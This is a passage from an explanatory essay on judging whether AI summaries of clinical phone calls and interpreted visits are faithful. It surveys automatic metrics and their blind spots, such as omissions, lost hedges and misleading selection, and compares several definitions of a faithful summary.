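For the doctor, the cream is probably the only major error, because it could lead to a wrong conclusion about the cause of the rash. The score would be 1 + 3 ÷ 5 = 1.6. The mother already knows what she did with the old cream and what she said about penicillin. But the time limit and the fever are instructions to her, so for her those two errors are major and the score is 2 + 2 ÷ 5 = 2.4. Someone could dispute each of these judgments, but a single severity score for a summary with two kinds of reader would be misleading.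 A clinic that sends the same text to both should score it once for each reader.

Adding up errors also lets small ones outweigh a very dangerous one. At 5:1, a wrong dose counts the same as five missing details, and a summary whose only error is fatal would score 1.0, an excellent result. The scale that Nápoles and colleagues adapted originally had a fifth grade, "potentially life threatening", which they dropped because they saw no such errors. A clinic could restore that grade, reject any summary containing an error of that grade, whatever its total score, and use the weighted score to compare the summaries that pass.

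### When an AI scribe hears an interpreter

Interpreting errors and summarizing errors can also combine. Rabotin and colleagues gave two AI scribes 20 scripted interpreting errors (omissions, substitutions and additions) modeled on those in earlier clinical studies. One scribe carried 11 of the 20 into its notes (55%) and the other carried 12 (60%). A difference of one error is too small to show which product is better.

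The researchers planted the errors, so these percentages don't measure how often the scribes make errors in general. They also count "more than three months" instead of "three months" the same as a missed symptom. The scribes carried over omissions most often, six of nine for one scribe and seven of nine for the other. Each scribe carried over four of the seven substitutions, but only one of the four additions.

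The individual cases are more informative than the percentages:

| What the speaker said | What the interpreter said | What the notes recorded | Did the error carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician: two Tylenol every 6 hours | Every 4 hours | Both: every 6 hours | No |
| Clinician: use the steroid cream for no more than 10 days | No limit | One gave the limit, one did not | Only in the note without the limit |
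| Clinician: any black stools or bright red blood? | Any bright red blood? | Both: neither | Yes, in both |
| Patient: I don't hear well, and my ear rings | My ear rings | One: ringing, "no other hearing problems". The other: ringing | Yes, in both |
| Patient's side: he coughs at night and wheezes | He coughs at night | One included the wheezing, one did not | Only in the note without it |

In the last case, one scribe evidently used the original Spanish and recovered a symptom that the interpreter had dropped. In the hearing case, the interpreter left out the patient's statement that he or she didn't hear well, and the same scribe wrote that there was no problem. This was worse than repeating the omission because it contradicted the patient.

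### Whose words should the note follow?

In both the Tylenol and "black stools" cases, the scribes seem to have followed the clinician's English and ignored what the interpreter told the patient. Rabotin and colleagues count this as avoiding the error in one case and spreading it in the other, so the cases look like opposites in the table.

They acknowledge that the second case is borderline, because the interpreter left black stools out of the question but the note includes them. They still counted it as a carried-over error because the omission led to a false denial in the final note. If they had excluded such borderline cases, the rates would have been 45% and 55%.

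The patient's "No" answered the interpreter's question, not the clinician's, so the conversation supports "no bright red blood" and gives no information about black stools. A definition of faithfulness has to explain why the note is wrong even though every part of it seems to have a source. For anything a patient reports, the note should follow the patient's own words, read as a reply to what the interpreter asked.

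Instructions are harder because readers use the note for two purposes. A doctor who reads it next month wants to know what the clinician recommended, which was every 6 hours. But a nurse who phones the patient tomorrow needs to know what the patient was told, which was every 4 hours. A note with only the clinician's version is faithful to the clinician but omits the most dangerous error in the visit. Similarly, the note that included the 10-day limit on the steroid cream did better by the researchers' count, but anyone who reads it will assume that the patient knows about the limit.

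The source conversation includes the interpreter's utterances as well as everyone else's, so a faithful note can't silently pick one side when they conflict. It could say:

> Clinician advised two tablets every 6 hours. Interpreter said every 4 hours. Patient denies bright red blood in stool; interpreter did not ask about black stools.

Readers wouldn't want this level of detail for every small difference. For routine visits like those Jackson and colleagues recorded, a note listing every alteration would contain about 35. Severity gives a reason to mention the dose and the black stools but leave out the "little lemon" that one interpreter added to a recommendation of honey and a humidifier.

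This would require the scribe to understand both languages well and to notice the conflict. The wheezing case suggests that, in August 2025, at least one of the scribes could sometimes understand both languages well enough. But a scribe can mistranslate, and if it overruled the interpreter without telling anyone, it might replace a correct rendition with its own mistake. It would be safer to flag the conflict while the patient is still in the room and the clinician can ask the question again.

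## Automatic faithfulness metrics and their blind spots

The severity studies relied on doctors reading transcripts, which is too slow for a clinic that produces thousands of notes a week. Developers therefore use automatic metrics, which are programs that score a summary by comparing it with its source or with another summary. Most check whether the source supports what the summary says. Detecting what the summary should have included but didn't is harder to automate.

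### Counting shared words

The oldest metrics need a reference, a summary or translation written by a person. ROUGE, long the standard for summaries, counts how many of the reference's words or short word sequences also appear in the machine's version. BLEU, its counterpart in translation, checks how many of the machine's word sequences appear in the reference and penalizes very short sentences. Downie and Moorkens (2026), in *What do the metrics mean?*, point out that such metrics were meant only to tell developers quickly whether a change had improved their system.

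Suppose the reference is "Use the new cream twice a day for no more than 10 days." A summary that drops the word "no" keeps 12 of the 13 words (92%) but reverses the limit. The summary "Apply it morning and evening, 10 days at most" is correct but shares only "10" and "days" with the reference (15%).

BERTScore, a later metric, compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what words mean in context. It can therefore give credit for "apply" in place of "use". But "twice a day" and "three times a day" are also close in meaning, so although the mother needs to know which one the nurse said, BERTScore can give credit for the wrong one.

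### Entailment models

An entailment metric does without the reference and compares the summary directly with the source. *Faithful by Design* (2026) used one to score 1,800 AI summaries of clinical trials. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the whole trial record as the premise.
2. Take each sentence of the summary as a hypothesis.
3. Have a small language model estimate the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis.
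4. Report the share of sentences with a probability above 0.5.

The cutoff hides how far each sentence's score is from 0.5. A summary with four sentences at 0.51 scores 100%, while one with three sentences at 0.99 and one at 0.45 scores 75%. "He has a penicillin allergy" could easily score just above 0.5, since the mother said she thought so, and it would then count as much as an indisputable sentence.

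### Questions and answers

A question-answering metric picks a phrase from the summary, such as "penicillin", and generates a question that the phrase answers, such as "What is the boy allergic to?" A second model answers the question from the transcript. If its answer matches the phrase, the metric treats the phrase as supported.

This works well for names and doses. It works badly for doubt, because the answer is "penicillin" whether the mother was certain or guessing.

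The method also works in reverse, with questions drawn from the transcript and answered from the summary. The question "How long can the mother use the new cream?" would then reveal a missing time limit. But the transcript also yields questions about the greeting, so somebody has to decide which questions matter.

### Checking claims one at a time

FActScore, from 2023, splits a text into short claims and checks each one. According to *CHI* (2026), a paper on measuring hallucination by type, FActScore established this approach by checking biographies against Wikipedia. This measures factuality, so a developer who wants to measure faithfulness has to replace Wikipedia with the transcript. SAFE, a later method, adds web searches, which can't establish what someone said on a phone call.

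Splitting a summary into claims helps locate errors. "The nurse advised a new cream twice daily for 10 days" contains at least three claims, and only the duration is doubtful. But splitting can also introduce errors. If a program turns "She thinks he is allergic to penicillin" into "He is allergic to penicillin", it removes the doubt, and a faithful summary may then fail the check. When splitting summaries of conversations, the program needs to keep the speaker and any hedge in each claim.

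### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the source, the summary and instructions in plain language. It can grade the whole summary, label each sentence or look for a single fact, which makes it the most flexible method. It is also the hardest to characterize, because changing the prompt or model in effect changes the metric.

*Averaging Bias* (2026) reports error rates for model judges, measured against an annotator who labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries in four benchmarks without seeing the models' answers. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10.0% to 14.3% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest judge, disagreed on up to 28.6%.

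These summaries averaged about five sentences. If the errors are independent, a 10% error rate per sentence gives a five-sentence summary a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of at least one wrong label. At 14.3%, the chance is 54%. The annotator could be wrong too, and both models are much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, so a clinic using a stronger judge might do considerably better.

### Two scores for one summary

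Here is another invented summary of the mother's call:

> The mother says her son's rash began three or perhaps four days ago. She thinks he is allergic to penicillin, but says he was never tested. The nurse advised using a new cream twice a day and calling back if he has a fever. The nurse promised to ask the doctor whether he can go to school.

Claim-based evaluation usually produces two scores:

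faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims in the summary

completeness = key facts covered ÷ all key facts

The summary makes six claims: when the rash began, what the mother thinks about the allergy, the lack of a test, the cream twice a day, the advice about fever, and the promise. The call supports all six, so faithfulness is 6 ÷ 6, or 100%. The missing 10-day limit does not affect the score because it is not a claim in the summary.

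Completeness depends on the list of key facts. The table has one list for the mother, one for the doctor, and one for a receptionist who arranges follow-up calls.

| Key fact | In the summary? | Mother | Doctor | Receptionist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rash began three or four days ago | Yes | | ✓ | |
| Possible penicillin allergy, never tested | Yes | | ✓ | |
| She has stopped the old cream only on his face | No | | ✓ | |
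| She blames the old cream for his sister's asthma | No | | ✓ | |
| Use the new cream twice a day | Yes | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Use it for no more than 10 days | No | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Call back if he has a fever | Yes | ✓ | | ✓ |
| The school question is waiting for the doctor | Yes | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| **Completeness** | | **3 of 4 (75%)** | **4 of 7 (57%)** | **2 of 2 (100%)** |

The score also depends on how finely someone divides the facts. Suppose the mother's list has a single entry for the cream, "Use the new cream twice a day for no more than 10 days". A strict evaluator would mark it as missed and score the summary 2 out of 3 (67%), while a lenient one would accept the mention of the cream and score it 100%.

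*TrueBrief* (2026), a method for training small models to summarize, uses the average of the two scores as its main measure, because longer summaries tend to be more complete but give the model more chances to hallucinate. Scored against the mother's list, this summary would average (100 + 75) ÷ 2 = 87.5%. A summary that covered all four of her key facts but invented one claim in four would get the same score. The average alone doesn't show whether a summary left out a key fact or invented a claim.

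### Learning the key facts from old notes

Writing a list of key facts for every conversation takes a lot of work. *OmitEHR* (Lin, 2026) instead uses summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use to learn which sentences of a patient's notes they tended to include. It then flags any sentence that clinicians would probably have included but the AI summary doesn't cover.

It predicted clinicians' choices better than the other methods Lin tested, including an LLM judge. The check took under 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents per summary.

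This makes the choice of key facts less arbitrary, because the list reflects what many clinicians did. It also carries over their habits, so if clinicians at a hospital rarely wrote down a relative's doubts about an allergy, the program would learn to treat such doubts as unimportant. Clinicians mostly write for other clinicians, so their notes are a better guide to the doctor's list of key facts than to the mother's.

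### What each method can catch

The next table shows which errors each method should detect, based on its design. These are predictions, and real tools will vary. The table has no column for LLM judges because the errors they catch depend on the model and its instructions.

| Error and example | Word overlap | Entailment or claim check | Questions from the summary | Key-fact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
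| Material omission: no 10-day limit | Slightly, if the reference has it | No | No | Yes, if the limit is on the list |
| Lost hedge: "He is allergic to penicillin" | Barely | Sometimes | Rarely | Only if the key fact includes the doubt |
| Wrong speaker: "The nurse blames the old cream for the asthma" | Barely | Often, if the transcript labels speakers | If a question asks who | Only if the key fact names the speaker |
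| Misleading selection: "The mother asked about school. The nurse did not answer." | Slightly | No | No | Yes, if the promise is on the list |
| Error across remarks: "She says she has stopped the old cream" | Barely | Only if the checker considers her correction | Only if the answer takes in her correction | Only if the correction is on the list |

#### Omissions

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) explains why omissions are so hard to detect: there is no passage in the summary to check. Its own method changes the source instead:

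1. Choose a fact in the source, such as the 10-day limit.
2. Replace it with a plausible alternative, such as a 5-day limit.
3. Have a language model calculate how probable the same summary is, word by word, given each version of the source.
4. Compare the two probabilities.

If the summary mentions 10 days, the summary should become much less probable when the source has 5 instead. If the summary never mentions a limit, its probability should hardly change. This method avoids asking a judge whether anything is missing, but someone still has to pick the fact in step 1.

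LLM judges have particular trouble with omissions. In an example from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a judge that assessed a clinical note as a whole passed all three versions of it. Checking one fact at a time revealed a missing fact, and a physician who reviewed the note blind agreed. Looking for a specific fact, such as a 10-day limit, is easier because the model only has to search a short text. To decide whether anything important is missing, it must also work out what should be there.

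The same paper cites a 2026 study by DeLucia and colleagues in which judges of clinical completeness did little better than chance. The study measured AUC, the probability that a judge gives a better score to a randomly chosen complete note than to an incomplete one, so guessing would give 0.5. Better prompts seemed to help, but they mostly made the judges stricter or more lenient with every note, which doesn't help them tell complete notes from incomplete ones.

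Human reviewers seem to have less of this weakness. In an earlier experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians caught planted omissions about as often as planted objective mistakes. A clinic that has people check a sample of notes should therefore have them look for omissions first, since the software is least reliable there.

#### Hedges and speakers

Entailment models can catch a lost hedge, but mainly when the hypothesis is about what the mother said and not about the boy.

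A statement attributed to the wrong speaker is easier to detect in principle, since a labelled transcript shows who said what. Word-overlap metrics are nearly useless for this, because swapping a mother and a nurse in a summary that mentions both leaves the count of shared words unchanged.

In Ramnath and colleagues' tests, even the best LLM judges made many mistakes on misattributed speakers and on claims presented as fact.

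A single score also doesn't show which kind of error a summary contains. *CHI* notes that three wrong names and three wrong numbers get the same score under most metrics, though they need different fixes. It proposes separate scores for entities, relations and quantities. A version for conversations would also need scores for speaker and certainty.

#### Selection

A summary might read, "The mother asked whether her son can go to school. The nurse did not answer." Both sentences are true, so the summary's faithfulness score is 2 out of 2. But it omits the nurse's promise to check with the doctor, so a clinic manager who read it would think the nurse had ignored the question.

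Checking claims individually cannot find this false impression, because it comes from the two sentences together and from what is missing after them. A key-fact check finds it only if someone listed the promise as a key fact. An LLM judge could list what a reader would conclude from the summary and compare those conclusions with the transcript. This is promising for selection errors, but the judge would have to predict a reader's inferences, and models tend to guess at those too.

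#### Errors across several remarks

Long transcripts don't fit into small entailment models, so some metrics split the source into pieces, compare each summary sentence with every piece and keep the highest score. This is a sensible way to find support for a sentence, but it is bad at detecting later corrections. Suppose a mother says something about an old cream and later takes part of it back. A summary sentence that repeats her first remark scores high against the piece containing that remark, and the metric discards the low score from the piece containing her correction.

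A judge that reads the whole transcript avoids this problem but can still pair a reply with the wrong remark. In the staged visit with the question about black stools, a judge given only the clinician's English and the patient's "No" would approve the false denial. It would also need the interpreter's version of the question to catch the error.

### When the metric marks down good compression

So far the metrics have been too lenient. They can also be too strict, giving a lower score to a shorter or more general version even when it serves its audience well. Interpreting researchers have studied this problem more than summarization researchers, because many automatic metrics for interpreting were built for written translation.

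In an example from *Towards the evaluation of automatic simultaneous speech translation from a communicative perspective* (Fantinuoli and Prandi, 2021), a speaker said in English that "we've not spent enough energy, time, and money" on protecting healthcare workers. The interpreter said in Italian that we really have to do more to protect them, while a machine translated the sentence almost word for word.

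The interpreter's version is enough for most listeners and easier to take in. But it leaves out the statement that past spending was too low, which would matter to someone asking who was responsible. Fantinuoli and Prandi concede that their rating scale can't show whether the interpreter's change was justified.

Wein et al. (2024), in *Barriers to Effective Evaluation of Simultaneous Interpretation*, measured the effect of compression directly. They used 590 sentences from Italian speeches in the European Parliament, each with a written English reference translation, a professional's live interpretation, and a machine translation of the transcript.

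All five metrics tested scored the machine translations higher than the interpreters' versions. MetricX, which Google trained on people's ratings of translations, gave averages of 0.735 for the machine and 0.593 for the interpreters. Two human raters also preferred the machine's versions, so the metrics weren't simply biased. The raters gave less than the top grade for meaning to 133 of the machine's sentences and 350 of the interpreters'.

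That 350 includes some good interpreting, though. The raters' instructions allowed an interpreter to omit non-essential content and still get the second-highest grade, "Most", so an interpreter who made only sensible cuts could miss the top grade on every sentence.

To isolate compression, Wein and colleagues had a language model summarize the machine translations one sentence at a time. The average MetricX score fell from 0.735 to 0.682. Paraphrasing the same translations raised it slightly, to 0.759, so new wording alone was not the problem. The more a sentence shrank, the lower it scored:

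| Length of the summarized sentence, as a share of the reference | Average MetricX score |
|---|---|
| Up to 25% | 0.546 |
| 25% to 50% | 0.595 |
| 50% to 75% | 0.682 |
| More than 75% | 0.742 |

Wein and colleagues argue that a metric shouldn't penalize summarizing if no meaning is lost. They admit they can't guarantee that their own summaries lose no meaning, which is a serious gap. A sentence cut to a quarter of its length has very probably lost something, so a lower score may be justified.

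One of their interpreter examples has the same weakness. An Italian speaker argued that local politicians must be to blame for a waste crisis in Naples, since recycling worked well elsewhere in Italy. The interpreter kept the accusation but left out the comparison that supported it. MetricX gave this 0.649, compared with 0.771 for the machine translation, and it is hard to say the metric was wrong.

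Retraining the metric on interpreting data improved it. Wein and colleagues trained it on part of their data and tested it on the rest, and its correlation with the human ratings of meaning rose from 0.62 to 0.70, where 1 would be perfect. The data came from two raters and one language pair, so a metric for AI summaries would need its own ratings.

### Coverage without quality

Completeness scores can be wrong in the same way. In *Comparing machine and human simultaneous interpreting* (2026), which Ding summarizes, Pan and Seeber compared four machine systems with professional interpreters on re-enacted conference scenes in five target languages. The machines had higher median coverage, which is roughly how many segments of the original have a counterpart in the rendition.

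Pan and Seeber warn against concluding that the machines were more complete, because the measure can count professional compression as omission. If an interpreter merges a repeated point into one sentence, the second occurrence may be scored as missing.

They calibrated the automatic metrics on experts' ratings of the human interpreters, but no expert rated the quality of the machines' output. A metric that works on human renditions may not work on machine ones, since Ding found that human and machine interpreters make different kinds of errors. The materials were also all prepared conference discussion, which is quite different from a phone call about a rash.

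Coverage of every segment would be an even worse target for a summary, because it would reward a summarizer for giving the greeting its own sentence.

### Which human ratings count?

Researchers usually validate a metric by checking whether its scores agree with human ratings. This only works if the raters agree with one another to some extent.

Fantinuoli and Prandi asked six raters with a background in interpreting or translation to score five two-minute extracts. The raters judged intelligibility without seeing the original, and gave the interpreters 85% and the machine 73%. They judged informativeness against the original, and gave the machine 75% and the interpreters 73%, but a two-point gap means very little with so few extracts. Agreement between the raters was also low. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, ranged from 0.44 to 0.68, and only the ratings of the machine's informativeness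 reached 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

Their examples show why the two scores need to stay separate. The machine misheard "ICOs", a way of raising money with digital coins, and produced Italian for "iced pious", which any listener would recognize as a mistake. An interpreter turned "overestimating" into "underestimating", but the raters gave that segment a median of 5 out of 6 for intelligibility because it read well.

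In *Exploring the Correlation between Human and Machine Evaluation of Simultaneous Speech Translation*, Wang and Fantinuoli (2024) had 18 people rate the accuracy of human and machine interpreting of 12 English speeches into Spanish. They compared these ratings with the scores from several reference-free automatic methods. Asking GPT-3.5 to rate the similarity of each pair of sentences from 1 to 5 matched the human ratings best. But the raters agreed little with each other, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.096.

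The figure probably exaggerates the disagreement, since this kind of kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as a complete mismatch. Even so, it is hard to know what a metric has learned to imitate when the 18 people it learned from had such different ideas of accuracy. GPT-3.5 is also long obsolete, so its lead over the other methods is out of date.

Agreement on an overall score doesn't guarantee agreement on particular errors either. Ding (2026) found in *Comparing Human and AI-Assisted Evaluation of Interpreting Performance* that ChatGPT-4o did not consistently reproduce trained evaluators' error annotations.

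### The argument for judging by purpose

Downie and Moorkens go further and argue that no automatic metric can measure the quality of interpreting on its own. Their January 2026 paper reviews earlier research and reports no new experiment. They call existing metrics "backwards-looking" because these measure how closely a rendition matches a source or reference and don't account for what the listeners needed it for.

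They support this with studies of what people want from interpreters. At one philosophy conference, everyone who used the interpreting said that fidelity to the speaker's meaning mattered most, but no two agreed on what fidelity meant. In another study, people described interpreters as uninvolved conduits when asked about interpreting in general, but when asked about the event they were attending, they wanted the interpreter to explain cultural terms and clear up misunderstandings.

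Researchers disagree in similar ways. Two studies of church interpreting found that interpreters added connecting words. One study treated these additions as a help to the congregation, and the other counted them as errors.

Automatic metrics tend to agree more with human raters when the raters follow a highly structured scoring guide. Downie and Moorkens think this is because the guide makes raters work more like the metric, by ignoring context, though the structure could instead be making them more reliable.

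Other researchers have reached related conclusions from experience with machine interpreting. Fantinuoli (2026), in *Bridging the Usability Gap*, describes an "accuracy illusion", in which systems do well on benchmarks but fail to support a real interaction. Because machines already match or beat human interpreters on some metrics, Sperber and colleagues infer that benchmarks miss much of what makes humans better to work with.

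The argument applies to summaries, but more to completeness than to faithfulness. Whether a summary needs the mother's theory about asthma depends on who will read it, but a program doesn't need to know anything about the reader to check whether the nurse said 10 days or 10 weeks.

Judging by purpose also has difficulties. Downie and Moorkens want evaluators to ask first how far the interpreting achieved its aims in the situation, but the people involved may not judge this well. In one study that Downie and Moorkens cite, patients were much more satisfied with translation apps than medical staff were. A mother could be happy with a summary that omits the 10-day limit because she has no reason to think there was one.

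Downie and Moorkens would still use metrics to compare systems, get a first impression, or look for patterns in large collections, but always alongside a human assessment of the particular setting.

### EviSI: checking errors against the source

*EVISI* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces EviSI, an LLM-based evaluator for simultaneous interpreting that is meant to accept good compression and still catch errors. The researchers, most of them at Huawei, developed its criteria with professional interpreters.

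Before evaluating any rendition, it lists the source's "anchors" (names, terms, quantities and times) and "events" (statements, with their participants and conditions), and rates each item's importance from 1 to 3. The list then stays fixed, so every system is tested on the same items.

Next, EviSI checks whether each rendition conveys the listed items, accepting paraphrases and clear pronouns. Separate steps look for errors of logic, such as a swapped participant, and for problems of fluency. If two steps report the same error, it counts once. Ordinary code then subtracts the penalties from 100. For an anchor,

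penalty = 4 × importance × loss

where the loss is 0 for an equivalent meaning, 0.5 for a partial one, 0.8 for a missing one and 1 for a contradiction. Events use 5 in place of 4.

Suppose someone applied EviSI to a summary of the mother's call and gave the 10-day limit an importance of 3. The summary would lose 4 × 3 × 1 = 12 points for saying "for no more than 10 weeks", 9.6 for leaving the limit out, and 6 for saying "for 10 days" if EviSI scored that as partly right. It would lose 3.2 points for omitting "maybe four", with an importance of 1. These relative sizes are reasonable, and unlike most metrics, EviSI would show the evidence for each deduction.

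The validation is more extensive than for most interpreting metrics. Professional interpreters rated 2,034 outputs from six commercial systems, in nine sets of recordings between English and Chinese. Yan and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) ÷ all pairs

Six systems make 15 pairs. For English into Chinese, EviSI ranked all 15 as the interpreters did, so τ = 1. For Chinese into English, it matched 11, so τ = (11 − 4) ÷ 15 = 0.47, the same as a sentence-level version of BLEU. Averaged across the sets of recordings in each direction, it did better than every older metric tested:

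| Direction | EviSI, mean τ | Best older metric, mean τ |
|---|---|---|
| English into Chinese | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Chinese into English | 0.47 | 0.33 |

These results call for some caution. Yan and colleagues had no independent test set, so nobody knows how well EviSI would do on recordings that weren't used to develop it. The averages also don't show that EviSI failed on one Chinese set, where its ranking was slightly worse than chance (τ = −0.07), while COMET20, an older translation metric, reached 0.73. The human raters used criteria similar to EviSI's, which probably raised their agreement with it, as Downie and Moorkens would predict. The researchers also tried EviSI in other language directions, but had no human ratings to compare it with.

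EviSI was not clearly better than an older metric at judging single outputs. Its correlation with the interpreters' scores was 0.44 in one direction and 0.43 in the other, compared with 0.38 and 0.44 for the older metric, and the differences were within the margin of error. EviSI may help a clinic choose between two products, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a particular note is safe to send.

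Yan and colleagues also allow only modest condensation. In their main example, the best rendition shortens a repeated warning without losing its message. A summary condenses much more and drops whole topics. Since EviSI doesn't adjust for length, a summary that left out 32 minor anchors would lose more than 100 points and score 0, even if it served its reader well.

Adapting EviSI to summaries would require adding an importance of 0 for details that a particular reader doesn't need. The current scoring has no 0, and the researchers changed any 0 to 1 when they rescored existing reports. On the mother's copy, "maybe four" could be 0 while the 10-day limit stayed at 3. On the doctor's copy, "maybe four" could be 1. The program could apply these weights consistently, but a person who knows what each reader will do with the summary would have to set them.

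## Five definitions of a faithful summary, tested

A clinic has to decide what it means by a faithful summary before it can set the weights in a tool like EviSI. At least five definitions are plausible, and some summaries of the mother's call are faithful under some of them but not others.

Support and coverage are close to what automatic metrics already measure. Speaker acceptance and fidelity to a brief adapt ideas from interpreting and translation theory. Reader equivalence is new, as are the exact wordings below, the test summaries and the scoring procedure. Nobody has tried them with real evaluators.

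### Support

> A summary is faithful if every claim in it follows from the conversation.

As before, a claim follows if the evaluator can't think of an ordinary situation that fits the speakers' words but makes the claim false. This definition is appealing because the evaluator needs only the transcript and the summary. Two clinics with different needs should reach the same verdict, because neither has to decide who the reader is or what matters to that reader.

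But suppose a summary for the doctor contains this sentence:

> The mother asked whether her son can go to school, and the nurse raised no objection.

The call supports both halves of the sentence. The nurse didn't object, but she didn't give permission either, and she promised to ask the doctor. A doctor who reads the sentence will probably think the nurse has dealt with the question.

Philosophers distinguish this kind of misleading from lying. Stokke's *Lying and Misleading in Discourse* retells the case of Samuel Bronston. At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had had one for about six months. That was true, but he had also had a large personal account in Switzerland. The US Supreme Court decided in 1973 that a merely misleading answer was not perjury.

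Stokke argues that the same words can be a lie or merely misleading, depending on the question they answer. In one of his examples, Doris insulted her boss, Sean, at a party. They stayed friends, and she later lost her job in cutbacks. "She insulted Sean at a party" is a lie if someone asks why she lost her job, but only misleading if someone asks how she gets on with Sean.

This matters for summaries because many clinical notes have headings, and a heading works like a question. The sentence "the nurse raised no objection" only hints at permission in running text, but under the heading "Can he go to school?" it becomes a direct, wrong answer. An evaluator who checks the sentence without its heading will miss the difference.

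Philosophers disagree about whether misleading is any better than lying. Barber notes in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* (2019) that some consider lying a distinctive wrong, while others think it morally equivalent to deliberately leaving out relevant truths. Leth argues in *Lying and Misleading in Context* (2022) that there is no good reason to draw the distinction. Much of this debate concerns what a speaker believed and intended, which is hard to apply to a language model, and the doctor is misinformed whether the summary is false or misleading.

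*Truthfully Misleading* adds that people who imply something false can later insist that their words were literally true, and so leave part of the responsibility with the hearer. A company whose summarizer scores 100% on support could make the same defense.

### Support plus coverage

> A summary is faithful if it makes only claims that follow from the conversation and includes every key fact on a list fixed in advance.

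If the nurse's promise is on the list, a summary that replaces it with "raised no objection" no longer counts as faithful. Evaluators also have to argue about what matters before they see the summary, when they have less reason to favor one product over another.

A summary can still include every key fact and mislead. Suppose one that covers everything on the doctor's list contains this sentence:

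> She blames the old cream for his sister's asthma, and the nurse advised a new one.

Nothing is missing or false, but many readers will conclude that the nurse changed the cream because of the mother's theory. Nobody on the call said that. An evaluator could add "The nurse gave no reason for the new cream" to the list, but would have to foresee every false impression of this kind.

The definition is also sometimes too strict. "The nurse set a time limit on the new cream" omits the number of days, so the summary fails if the 10-day limit is a key fact. The mother would still know there was a limit and could ask what it was. The sentence is incomplete, but it seems wrong to call it unfaithful.

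### Reader equivalence

> A summary is faithful for a given reader if it gives the same answer as the conversation to every question the reader will use it to settle, and does not mislead them on any other.

Stokke's way of representing questions, which comes from earlier work in linguistics, helps to write this formally. It treats a question as the set of its possible complete answers, exactly one of which is true. If Mary and two other people are in an office, "Who is working?" has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 complete answers, from all three to none. "Mary is working" rules out four of them.

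Let *Q* be the questions that the reader will use the summary to settle. For any question *q*, let *C*(*q*) be the answers that the whole conversation leaves open, and *S*(*q*) the answers that this reader would still consider possible after reading only the summary. The summary is faithful for this reader if

*S*(*q*) = *C*(*q*) for every question *q* in *Q*, and

*S*(*q*) ⊇ *C*(*q*) for every other question

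The symbol ⊇ means that *S*(*q*) contains everything in *C*(*q*) and possibly more. On questions outside *Q*, the summary can therefore be vague or silent, but it can't lead the reader to rule out an answer that the conversation leaves open.

There are four possible answers to where the mother is still using the old cream: both the boy's face and the rest of his body, only his face, only the rest of his body, or neither. After she corrects herself, "only the rest of his body" is the one answer consistent with the call.

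| Words in the summary | Answers left open | Faithful if the reader needs the answer? | Faithful if the reader doesn't? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She has stopped the old cream only on his face" | Only the rest | Yes | Yes |
| "She is still using some of the old cream" | Both, only the face, only the rest | No | Yes |
| Nothing about the old cream | All four | No | Yes |
| "She has stopped the old cream" | Neither | No | No |

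*S*(*q*) depends on what the reader would conclude, so a false implication counts the same as a false statement. The call doesn't settle whether the boy can go to school, but a doctor who reads "raised no objection" would conclude that he can. Silence can also mislead, as when a summary mentions no allergy and the doctor concludes that there is none.

The strengths of this definition are that one test covers omissions, additions and substitutions, and that a 40-word summary can leave out nearly everything and still pass. Its weakness is that a summary with an obvious error can also pass if the reader corrects the error. Suppose the summary says the nurse advised using the new cream "for no more than 10 weeks". A doctor who knows that nobody would recommend this cream for so long may recognize the slip, read it as 10 days and reach the right answer. The same summary would fail the support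 definition.

There is also a practical problem. The "other questions" are endless, so an evaluator can only check the ones that come to mind.

### Speaker acceptance

> A summary is faithful if each speaker would accept it as a report of what they said and meant.

Speakers usually know best what they meant, and interpreting theory gives meaning priority over words. The interpretive theory of translation began in 1968 and owes most to the interpreter and researcher Danica Seleskovitch. It divides the work into three stages, which *La Théorie Interprétative de la Traduction* (2023) lists as comprehension, deverbalization (letting go of the original words while keeping their sense) and re-expression.

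Gile (2019), in *Da comunicação à qualidade em interpretação e tradução*, defines the "Message" of a text as the information the sender wishes to convey to the receiver, including the sender's opinions and anything the sender wants the receiver to do. A summary keeps few of the speakers' words, so it needs a standard like this. But this definition leaves out what a speaker conveys unintentionally. Gile mentions nervousness, which a doctor might want to know about even if the mother was trying to hide it.

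Sperber and colleagues, who also put meaning first, give an example of the risk. A speaker invited to a party answers "I have to work", and the interpreter makes the refusal explicit by saying "No, I have to work."

Stokke uses the same reply in a story about deception. Dennis does have to work, but he is going to the party afterwards and wants his friend Rebecca to think he isn't. An interpreter who adds "No" to his answer turns it from misleading into a lie. A summarizer who writes "Dennis declined" does much the same, while "Dennis replied that he had to work" is accurate whatever he was planning.

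The call offers a simple counterexample to speaker acceptance. Suppose the mother reads an accurate summary, is embarrassed by her theory about the asthma and denies having mentioned it. By this definition, the summary would become unfaithful because she regrets what she said. Gile describes a similar problem in diplomacy, where negotiators sometimes back away from a position by claiming that the interpreter mistranslated them.

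Honest speakers are not very reliable either. In a classroom experiment that Gile recounts, a student gave a speech of just under two minutes and then listened to another student interpret it. The speaker missed two errors and reported three omissions that the interpreter had not made. This was only one speaker, but the speech was short and the speaker had just given it.

One could require acceptance only from an honest, attentive speaker who has the recording. Such a speaker would mostly be checking whether the recording supports the summary. But when a remark is ambiguous, the mother may be able to explain it better than anyone else. It therefore makes sense to treat a speaker's objection as evidence of what the speaker meant, but not as a veto.

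#### A speaker who wants a remark softened

Suppose the mother had called the doctor "useless" for prescribing the old cream, then immediately added, "Sorry, that's not fair." Sperber and colleagues report that interpreters may sometimes tone down a rude remark that the speaker immediately regrets, because it was in that sense unintentional. Interpreters must leave deliberate speech unchanged, even if it is impolite, dishonest or badly argued.

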